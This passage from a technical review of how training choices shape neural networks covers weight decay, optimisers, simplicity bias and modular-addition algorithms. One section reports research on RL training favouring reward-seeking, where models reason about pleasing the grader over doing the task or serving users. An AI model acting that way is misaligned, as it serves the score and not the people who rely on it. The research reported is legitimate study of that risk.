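These results assume squared error. In classification, the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights never converge, and the result also depends on how long training continues. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) studies this case in diagonal networks and finds that some of the limiting behaviour appears only at training losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Language models also use a classification loss, and no real training run gets close to such values, so a correct theorem about the limit can still be a poor guide to the network that training produces.

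### Why weight decay favours low rank

Weight decay adds an explicit preference, and its effect also depends on how the network combines its weights. Suppose a network uses two weights, a and b, only through their product m. Many pairs give the same product, and weight decay favours pairs with the smallest a² + b². Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, a² + b² is at least 2|m|, with equality when |a| = |b|. A squared penalty on the two weights therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product.

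The same holds for matrices. Every matrix M can be written as PΣQᵀ, where P and Q have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal. The diagonal entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of M. They are never negative, and they measure how much M stretches inputs along different directions. The rank of M is the number of nonzero singular values.

Now suppose M = AB, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squares of A's entries. Then

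σ₁ + σ₂ + … = tr(PᵀMQ) = tr((PᵀA)(BQ)) ≤ ‖A‖·‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that multiplying by Pᵀ or Q cannot increase the sum of squares. The second follows from the same argument as for two numbers. Both become equalities when A = P√Σ and B = √ΣQᵀ, if the inner dimension is large enough. So the smallest weight-decay penalty for weights that produce M is the sum of M's singular values, called the nuclear norm.

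For example, suppose the product M = AB should match a target matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.5 times the nuclear norm of M. The penalty subtracts 0.5 from each singular value, stopping at zero, so the best M has singular values 2.5, 0.5 and 0, which lowers its rank from 3 to 2. If the network had stored M as a single matrix, a squared penalty of ¼‖M‖² would have divided each value by 1.5 instead, giving 2, 0.67 and 0.13 and leaving the rank at 3.

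Attention heads contain two products of this type. A head's match score depends on the product of its query and key matrices, and what it adds to the residual stream depends on the product of its value and output matrices. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that every local minimum of the loss with squared penalties on A and B is also a minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on AB. The result holds even when the rest of the network is nonlinear.

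They also showed that the two penalties become equal exponentially fast during training. Under gradient descent with tiny steps and weight decay λ, the loss gradients cancel out of the equation for the imbalance between the two matrices, which leaves

d/dt (AᵀA − BBᵀ) = −2λ(AᵀA − BBᵀ)

The imbalance therefore shrinks like e^(−2λt), and once it is gone, ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) equals the nuclear norm of AB. So the pressure towards low rank can start well before training converges.

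In experiments on vision and language models, weight decay substantially reduced the rank of both products. This is some of the best evidence that a theorem of this type applies to realistic networks. However, the low rank sometimes made language models worse, and giving the attention layers their own weight-decay setting helped. The derivation is also less exact for many current models. For example, rotary position encoding places a distance-dependent rotation between the query and key matrices, so the attention scores no longer depend on a single product.

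A matrix of rank 10 takes far fewer numbers to store than a full-rank one. It also limits an attention head to comparing tokens along ten directions, although the proof doesn't show that those directions correspond to human concepts.

### Few neurons and short formulas

A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a contributes a·ReLU(w·x) to the output. Doubling w and halving a leaves this contribution unchanged, so the argument about products applies again, and the smallest penalty for the contribution is |a|·‖w‖. Weight decay on a network with one hidden layer therefore amounts to penalising the sum of |a|·‖w‖ over all neurons. Like the ℓ1 norm, this penalty can push the contributions of many neurons to zero.

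The preference for few neurons is weaker than it may seem. For a ReLU network with one input and infinite width, Woodworth and colleagues cite a theorem that very weak weight decay favours functions with a small value of

∫ |f″(x)| dx

This is the total change in the function's slope. Each neuron can add one kink, which adds to the total the amount by which the slope changes there. Suppose the data are f(0) = 0, f(1) = 0, f(2) = 0.5 and f(3) = 1.5. A single kink at x = 1.5, where the slope goes from 0 to 1, fits these points perfectly. So do two kinks, at x = 1 and x = 2, each of which adds 0.5 to the slope. The total change is 1 either way, so weight decay penalizes both fits equally. A fit with few neurons is always among the best ones, but training may find one with more.

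Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, comes closer to a readable description. He studied a toy network with discrete weights and yes-or-no inputs, and proved that its architectures correspond one-to-one to logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which join groups of conditions by "or", as in "(A and B) or (C and not D)". The smallest weights that compute a function correspond to its shortest formula, so weight decay penalises formula length. This improved generalisation significantly in Mingard's experiments.

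A function's complexity can depend heavily on the language used to describe it. Parity takes one line in an ordinary programming language, but in disjunctive normal form the parity of n bits needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups, one for every string with an odd number of ones. For seven bits, that is 64 groups. A network biased toward short formulas of this type will therefore be strongly biased against parity. Ordinary networks, however, have continuous weights and no known exact correspondence with such formulas.

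### Large steps and noisy gradients

The discussion so far has assumed infinitely small training steps, but real steps have a finite size, which limits where training can settle. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so large steps favour flatter minima. Simon and colleagues give this effect as an example of how theorists are beginning to understand hyperparameters.

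In the four-weight network with α = 10, the largest curvature at the end of training is about 8,000, so training can settle there only if the learning rate η is below 0.00025. At (0, 1), the curvature is about 32 if v₁ and v₂ are close to zero, which allows learning rates up to 0.0625. A large learning rate can therefore force the weights out of a lazy solution. However, the flattest perfect fit, with a curvature of 16, is (2, 0), which is as sparse as (0, 1) but uses the other input. So a preference for flat solutions and a small initial scale can both lead to sparse functions, but not necessarily the same one.

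Random variation between batches can also push weights toward zero. In a diagonal network, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the weight, and so is the noise in the gradient. If noise alternately multiplies a weight by 1.2 and by 0.8, each pair of steps multiplies it by 0.96, and after 100 pairs it has shrunk to under 2% of its initial size. The gradient restores weights that are needed to fit the data, but nothing restores the others.

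Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argued that something similar happens in ordinary deep networks. With a large learning rate, the loss stops falling for a while as the weights bounce between the sides of a valley, while noise slowly moves them along it towards sparser features. They trained networks without weight decay or any other explicit penalty and counted how many distinct neurons were active on a typical example, treating highly correlated neurons as one. The longer they kept the learning rate high before lowering it, the sparser the features became. The evidence for deep networks is experimental, as the mathematical analysis covers only simple models.

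A computation should be easier to trace when fewer neurons are active per example, because the explanation of each output has fewer parts. But each neuron may still have more than one meaning.

### Adam and Muon

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. A simplified version moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. In ordinary linear regression on the example x = (1, 2), y = 2, this version raises both coefficients together until they reach (0.67, 0.67), while gradient descent ends at (0.4, 0.8). The simplified Adam finds the fit whose largest coefficient is as small as possible, which is neither the sparse fit nor the one with the smallest sum of squares.

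Muon, a newer optimiser that several developers of language models have adopted, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the directions of the update but replaces its singular values with values close to 1. If a gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves about equally far in both. The small example has a single row of weights and so only one direction, and Muon ends at (0.4, 0.8), as gradient descent does.

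Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved a corresponding result for linear classifiers with several classes, in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, Adam and Muon each approach the classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin for a given size of the weight matrix. Size here means the largest entry for Adam and the largest singular value for Muon.

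Both measures depend only on the maximum. Once one singular value is large, Muon can raise the others to the same level without increasing its measure, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty would discourage this. The usual versions of Adam and Muon apply weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. Theorists have shown that weight decay then acts more like a cap on the largest entry (for Adam) or the largest singular value (for Muon) than like a squared penalty. The argument that weight decay leads to low rank therefore does not automatically apply to either optimiser.

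In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained with Muon had weight matrices with more even singular values than those trained with Adam, and learned rare facts better. The extra directions with sizeable singular values may therefore be useful, but they make the matrices harder to approximate with low-rank ones. Optimisers also affect how well a network works after its weights are rounded to fewer bits, which is another way to compress it.

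### Reinforcement learning in varied environments

All these results concern training on fixed examples. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many strategies may score well, so RL training also selects among them.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model's trait more or less common. They checked it empirically across several RL pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, where the model reasons about how to get a high score instead of just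 doing the task.

Some arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a fixed budget of practice is divided equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them gets 1% of the practice. Suppose also that practising a general strategy in one environment helps 5% as much in each of the others. In each environment, the general strategy then gets the equivalent of 1% + 99 × 1% × 5% = 5.95% of the budget, about six times as much as the trick. With only two environments, the general strategy would get 52.5% and the trick 50%, so the general strategy would have almost no advantage.

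An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, works this out in more detail. It resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(R − L)

Here p is the probability that an attempt uses reward-seeking, R is the average score when it does, and L is the average score when it does not. The toy model also lets R and L improve with practice, at different speeds, and lets practice in one environment carry over to others. Reward-seeking can take over because it scores better from the start or because its score improves faster. The lower p is at the start, the more environments are needed before reward-seeking takes over, and the relationship between initial p and the number of environments is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

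This outcome depends on two assumptions: that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average, and that it carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also treats every attempt as one of two types, and ordinary improvement at a task is assumed not to help a reward-seeker. *Physics of RL* describes such assumptions as strong and unrealistic. In a reply to the post, a reader pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably generalises across environments too. Varied environments might therefore favour useful general skills just as much.

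These models do not measure description length, though one strategy for 100 environments may well have a shorter description than 100 separate tricks. The models also describe behaviour, not circuits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which sets out the informal idea behind the toy model, predicts that a pattern of thought will spread if it leads to behaviour that training rewards, starting from whatever patterns were already likely. It explicitly does not claim that the network contains a separate mechanism for each motivation.

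The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of RL and used synthetic documents to teach them that their grader would reward one thing while users or other authorities wanted another. Versions with more RL were more likely to do what the grader would reward. In a December blog post, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported trying the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and not finding the effect. Both experiments compared different amounts of RL, so neither directly tests the prediction about more varied environments.

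## Experiments on untrained networks with random weights

Researchers can also study soft preferences without training a network. They give it random weights, record the function it computes, and repeat this many times. A function that appears often occupies a large share of the possible weight settings, so training may be more likely to produce it.

### Counting functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a small network with random weights. It has seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits, one output for each combination, fully describes a function. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them.

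They drew up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings and counted how often each string appeared. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. In fact, some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1/(89r)

so the most common one made up about 1% of the draws. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, though, because 10¹⁰ draws can't measure probabilities far below 10⁻¹⁰.

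The researchers measured complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a string from left to right and counts the distinct patterns needed to build it. A string of 128 zeros needs very few patterns, and a random string needs many. All the common functions had low complexity. They also tended to have short logical formulas and outputs that were less sensitive to changes in the input.

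The results fit a simplicity-bias bound from earlier work on other kinds of map:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Given the architecture and the rule for drawing weights, one could in principle calculate the probability of every function and assign shorter codes to the likelier ones, using about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. The shortest program for f therefore needs at most about that many bits, plus a fixed number to describe the network. Rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1 and K(f) as the true Kolmogorov complexity. When K(f) is Lempel-Ziv complexity instead, the bound is an empirical regularity and has not been proved.

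The bound doesn't explain why a network produces some functions more often than others. A network that produced all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would also satisfy it, since no function needs many more than 128 bits to describe. The bound is also only an upper limit on how often a function appears, so a simple function can still be rare.

### A proof for a single neuron

*Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves this for the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that the perceptron has no bias constant and that each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the other weights are. The number of n-bit inputs for which the output is 1 is then equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, each with probability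 2⁻ⁿ.

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 3 and 1, there are four cases:

| Weights | Inputs that give 1 | t |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| 3, −1 | 10, 11 | 2 |
| −3, 1 | 01 | 1 |
| −3, −1 | none | 0 |

Each combination of signs gives a different t, and all combinations are equally likely. The same holds for any number of inputs.

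With seven inputs, a random perceptron therefore outputs 0 for everything with probability 1/128. If we picked one of the 2¹²⁸ functions at random, the probability would be 2⁻¹²⁸. The perceptron can compute seven functions that output 1 for exactly one of the 128 input combinations, and they share another 1/128. Many more functions output 1 for about half the combinations, so each is much less likely on average. These evenly split functions have high entropy. Lopsided functions have low entropy, and very lopsided ones are also simple, because a short list of exceptions describes them.

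In very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for lopsided functions, which give the same answer for most inputs. This preference alone would not help with a task where half the answers are yes. But among functions with the same number t of yes answers, experiments often also showed a preference for low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The strength of that preference depended on how the weights were drawn.

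### Which components create the preference

ReLU networks were the main subject of these experiments, which left open whether other architectures behave the same way. *Neural Redshift* compared many architectures, mostly MLPs with two numerical inputs. The researchers drew random weights, computed the output at every point of a regular grid, and treated the result as a greyscale image. They measured its complexity in three ways:

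- Fourier frequency: they wrote the function as a sum of waves and averaged the frequencies, giving stronger waves more weight. If a wave of frequency 1 has strength 0.8 and a wave of frequency 10 has strength 0.2, the score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8.
- Polynomial order: they did the same with polynomials of increasing order instead of waves.
- Compressibility: they counted the patterns that Lempel-Ziv compression finds in the list of outputs.

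The three measures agreed closely. Virtually all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights, but other choices changed this:

| Component | Effect on random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low complexity at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (similar to ReLU) | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
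| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections | Very low complexity for all activations, even in deep networks |
| Layer normalisation | Weight size no longer matters |
| Gating (multiplying activations together) | Higher complexity, even with ReLU |
| Greater width | No effect |

Larger weights mostly stretch a ReLU network's function without adding bends, because multiplying ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Large weights turn its gentle slope into nearly a step, and later layers can combine many such steps into intricate patterns. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the nonlinear functions. Layer normalisation rescales the activations, which cancels the effect of larger weights.

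*Neural Redshift* also describes a network built to have no preference among frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set only their amplitudes and phases. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it generalises too badly to be useful in practice. Simplicity bias therefore depends on components that most modern networks happen to have, and is not a property of every neural network. *Neural Redshift* suggests that these components became popular partly because they produce this bias.

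Transformers contain some components that favour simpler functions and others that favour more complex ones, including normalisation and attention, which multiplies activations together. To measure the overall effect, the researchers gave untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, a random starting token and had each generate 100 tokens. On average, the sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation function with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. A model stuck repeating one token also produces a very compressible sequence, so this test is weaker evidence about the transformer's function than the grids are for small MLPs.

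A single complexity score does not capture the visible differences between the patterns that random ReLU and tanh networks produce. The Lempel-Ziv score also depends on the order of the inputs. In ordinary binary order, the function that copies the first of seven bits gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, but shuffling the inputs would make the same function's output look random. For a language model, nobody can list all the possible inputs, let alone count the functions it could compute.

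### Why many weight settings can mean a simple function

Suppose a network has 20 weights, each set randomly to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a function requires only five of them to have particular values, the other 15 are free, so 2¹⁵ of the 2²⁰ settings compute it, and its probability is 1/32. A function that requires 15 particular values has a probability of 1/32,768. The fewer weights that must have particular values, the more often the function appears, and the fewer bits we need to specify weights that compute it.

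The same applies to real networks, although their weights are continuous. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, gives the example of dead neurons, which don't activate on any input. A network with dead neurons behaves like a smaller network, and the weights leading out of those neurons can take any value. Researchers call this freedom degeneracy. Furman argues that it favours simple computations both in random sampling and in gradient descent. In sampling, degenerate solutions fill more of the weight space. In gradient descent, the gradient is zero along the directions that don't change the function, which makes it hard for training to leave a degenerate region.

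Layers add another source of degeneracy. In *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*, Gietelink Oldenziel points out that each way of splitting a function into one step per layer adds weight settings that compute it. Suppose each layer is equally likely to keep a single bit, flip it, replace it with 0 or replace it with 1. With one layer, each function has probability 1/4. With two layers there are 16 combinations, of which six always output 0, six always output 1, two keep the bit and two flip it. With three layers, each constant function accounts for 28 of the 64 combinations.

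In this example, depth favours the simplest functions, as it does in the theorem about ReLU layers. But depth makes random tanh networks more complex. The number of ways to split a function into steps doesn't alone determine whether depth favours simple functions, because the number of weight settings that produce each step also matters, and that number depends on the activation function.

Simplicity also depends on how a network implements a function. In replies to readers, Furman distinguishes a network's weights, the "effective program" they carry out and the resulting function. A function is simple in the usual sense if some short program computes it, but gradient descent depends on the implementation in the current weights. Two networks can compute the same function and still have different gradients, so training may change them in different ways. Defining an effective program precisely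 is an open problem.

Random sampling experiments record which function a network computes but not how it computes it, so they can't distinguish a network that applies a rule from one that stores a table of answers. This limits their use for studying interpretability.

### Whether the preference survives training

Suppose we draw random weights and keep only the networks that fit the training data. Among the functions that fit, each keeps its original relative frequency:

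P(f | data) = P(f)/P(data)

P(data) is the total probability of all the functions that fit the data. If gradient descent picked functions with roughly these probabilities, the results for untrained networks would also apply to trained ones.

For one seven-bit target function, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the probabilities of finding functions by training and by randomly sampling weights. They trained networks with Adam and a variant of stochastic gradient descent. Direct sampling would have taken too long, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of very wide random networks. The probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter. The comparison leaves out plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest version of the method, because it did not fit the training data at all.

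A stronger test is to change the preference and see whether training then finds different functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 neurons, because weight size barely affects the preference in ReLU networks. They increased the spread of the initial weights from 1 to 8, which moves the network into a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give nearly unrelated outputs. They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest.

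On simple targets, the networks with large initial weights made many more errors. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the networks with small weights typically learned simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did badly.

The chaotic network was still strongly biased toward simple functions. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias wasn't enough to offset the growing number of functions at higher complexity, which is roughly 2^K for complexity K. If each function's probability falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce functions of any complexity. If it falls only like 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 50.

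Changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, as the lazy and rich regimes show, and this might have caused the extra errors. To check, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions without using any information about training. They combined how often random networks produce each level of complexity with the chance that functions of that complexity fit the data. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predictions matched the main trends for both kinds of network. On two standard image datasets, larger initial weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalise worse, but those networks were too large for the same check.

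*Neural Redshift* found a similar link in trained networks. The task was to add several whole numbers, take the remainder after dividing by 10, 7 or 4, and say whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. Smaller divisors make the answer change more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network fitted the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three after the researchers tuned the scale of their activations.

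Simplicity also affects the order in which networks learn patterns. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on real images and tested them during training on synthetic ones. The synthetic images matched the real images in each class only in the average value of each pixel and in how pairs of pixels vary together. The networks classified these images well early in training, but got worse as they began to rely on more complicated patterns.

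The researchers also edited real images so that each pixel's range of values matched that of another class. A dog given the colours of a goldfish picture still looks like a dog to us, but for part of training the networks tended to classify such images by their colours. This tendency peaked after about 500 training steps.

Language models went through a similar sequence. Their loss first fell and then rose on text generated only from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. It later fell again as the models learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens. A network may therefore learn simple statistics first and still end up with a complex function.

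### The case for a separate role for gradient descent

Gradient descent may still help networks generalise, even though training and sampling agree on small problems. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that work, and in their own experiments Guess and Check did worse, especially with wide networks.

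Alexander and colleagues settled the question for a simplified problem, recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. The network is a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. They proved that with no activation function, or with one such as tanh, Guess and Check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data.

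The reason is easiest to see when each measurement is a single entry of the matrix. In a very wide network, each entry is a sum of many random terms, and different entries become nearly independent, so choosing weights that fit some entries gives almost no information about the others. Gradient descent from small initial weights still finds a good solution.

Adding layers has the opposite effect. With no activation function and a suitable normalisation, Guess and Check generalises better as depth increases, and eventually does so perfectly. A product of many random matrices usually has one singular value much larger than the rest, so it is already close to low rank.

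*Neural Redshift* found that width had no effect on complexity, but this theorem shows that width may still affect generalisation. However, the proof doesn't cover ReLU networks, where different outputs remain correlated even when the network is very wide.

Furman gives a different reason to expect a gap between random sampling and gradient descent. A large enough network can contain a pseudorandom generator in its weights, and random sampling would find it given unlimited time. Gradient descent can't find it in a realistic time, because that would break standard cryptography. A function can therefore have a short description and still be practically impossible to learn.

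Mingard and colleagues agree that gradient descent probably also biases networks towards useful functions, particularly by learning features, and that this may be important in large language models. Their evidence is stronger on why networks generalise at all than on why one well-designed network does better than another.

### Tasks where a preference for simplicity hurts

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where ReLU networks are biased toward functions that are too simple. They optimized the activation function, a curve that could bend freely at about 50 points. An inner loop trained a small MLP with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

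Searching for a better activation function hardly helped with image classification. A search that started from ReLU ended with a curve very similar to GELU, which is already widely used. The gains were larger when the network had to predict the class number of the same images as a numerical value, and on that task the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

ReLU networks also did worse than decision trees on most of 16 tabular datasets. In such data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. The learned activation functions closed the gap, and the best level of complexity varied by dataset.

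A preference for simplicity can also make a network rely on the wrong evidence. In one test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to give the right answer. ReLU networks used only the digit, which is easier to recognise, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with a different activation function relied more on the photograph, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the simpler features.

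The gains were clearest in arithmetic with remainders. Networks with a learned activation function reached high accuracy about ten times as fast as ReLU networks when adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 27. The learned function looked like a sine wave, and its frequency changed with the divisor. Remainders repeat at regular intervals, as sine waves do, so a function that is complex for a ReLU network may be simple for a network with a sine-like activation function.

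## Controlled training runs that show which algorithm the settings select

Two networks can solve every modular addition problem correctly and still use different algorithms. To find out which settings determine the algorithm, researchers keep the task and training data fixed, change one setting at a time, and inspect each trained network to identify its algorithm. The random starting weights also affect the result, so each setting needs several runs with different random seeds.

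Researchers have studied modular addition more closely than any other task of this kind. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, where 8 + 6 gives 2. The network gets no information about numerical order. Each number starts with a random vector, its embedding, and training adjusts these vectors along with the other weights.

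### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and found that the embeddings often formed a circle. They describe two algorithms that use such a circle. One, Clock, comes from earlier work by Nanda and colleagues.

Clock adds angles. Each hour on a clock face takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores the points as coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use the identities

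cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Both require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the values it moves between tokens by proportions that also depend on the tokens.

Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between 8 and 6 is 0.87 from the centre, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. For 11 + 3, which also gives 2, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 30°, and doubling that angle also gives 60°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the area around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

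A network can find a midpoint without multiplying the two inputs together. It can then double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. For 8 + 6, this approximation gives about 63° instead of 60°, which is still closest to the angle for 2. Trained networks use more elaborate versions, which later work explained as numerical integration.

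Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, which has no direction to double. Later steps cannot distinguish the pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. A network that uses Pizza therefore needs more than one circle.

### Turning attention up and down

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers in detail, using p = 59, which gives 3,481 pairs of numbers. They fixed Model A's attention so that both numbers always counted equally, and gave Model B ordinary, learned attention. Model A used Pizza, and Model B appeared to use Clock.

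Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, but their midpoint can be as little as 0.03 from the centre. Model A relied mainly on three circles, on which consecutive numbers are 17, 3 and 44 places apart. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the first circle, but their midpoints on the other two are 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, so the network can use those circles to find the answer. When the researchers kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%. A description of this network therefore has to include how the circles compensate for one another when a midpoint is close to the centre on one of them.

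They used two measures to classify networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output score responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two input numbers, a and b. In Pizza, the score depends only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, so both changes have the same effect and the measure is close to 100%. In Clock, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, so the measure is lower.

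Distance irrelevance is based on the score that the network gives to the correct answer:

q = (average spread of this score among pairs with the same difference a − b) / (spread of this score over all pairs)

Spread here means the standard deviation. In Pizza, the score falls as the midpoint gets closer to the centre, and the midpoint's distance from the centre depends only on a − b. Pairs with the same difference therefore get similar scores, so q is small.

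| | Model A (fixed attention) | Model B (learned attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

To find out where one algorithm gives way to the other, the researchers introduced a new hyperparameter, the attention rate α. It mixes the learned attention pattern M with a constant pattern J, in which every entry is 1:

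M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Model A corresponds to an attention rate of α = 0 and Model B to α = 1. In transformers of width 128, the measures changed fairly sharply from Pizza values to Clock values as α increased. When the researchers also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher α to learn Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the fully connected layers more capable, while attention gains less because it still gives only one number per pair of tokens. They did not test this explanation separately.

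This map leaves out most of the networks, even though the task has only 3,481 possible questions. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. In other networks the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The two explanations don't cover these networks, and the researchers left their algorithms for future work.

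### One algorithm or two

In two 2025 papers, overlapping teams argued that Clock and Pizza differ much less than they seemed to. For *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including transformers with both kinds of attention. They conclude that all these networks use the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

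The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone leaves many candidates. In a trained network, each circle narrows down the answer much as a remainder does, but only approximately.

For example, suppose each of Model A's three circles gives every candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of its angle from the correct answer. The correct answer scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 3. A candidate seven away from the correct answer is right next to it on the first circle and scores 0.99 there, but it scores −0.62 and 0.19 on the other two, for a total of only 0.56.

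McCracken and colleagues define a circle's frequency as the number of places between consecutive numbers on it. They proved that if a network's frequencies are random, a number of them proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from all the others with high probability, where n is the modulus (called p above). Squaring the modulus therefore only doubles this number. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly in proportion to log n.

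McCracken and colleagues also found that adding trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer greatly shortens the description. A one-hidden-layer MLP in which each number has its own fixed input unit learns about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for n = 59. With either addition, it learns only a few. They say they don't know why.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues objected more directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They examined the input to the MLP's first layer and found Pizza's midpoints in networks with either kind of attention, even in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

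Their argument starts from the observation that the input to each neuron in this layer is close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Let A and B be the angles of the two numbers on a circle, and let φ be the shift of both waves. Then

cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ) = (cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ

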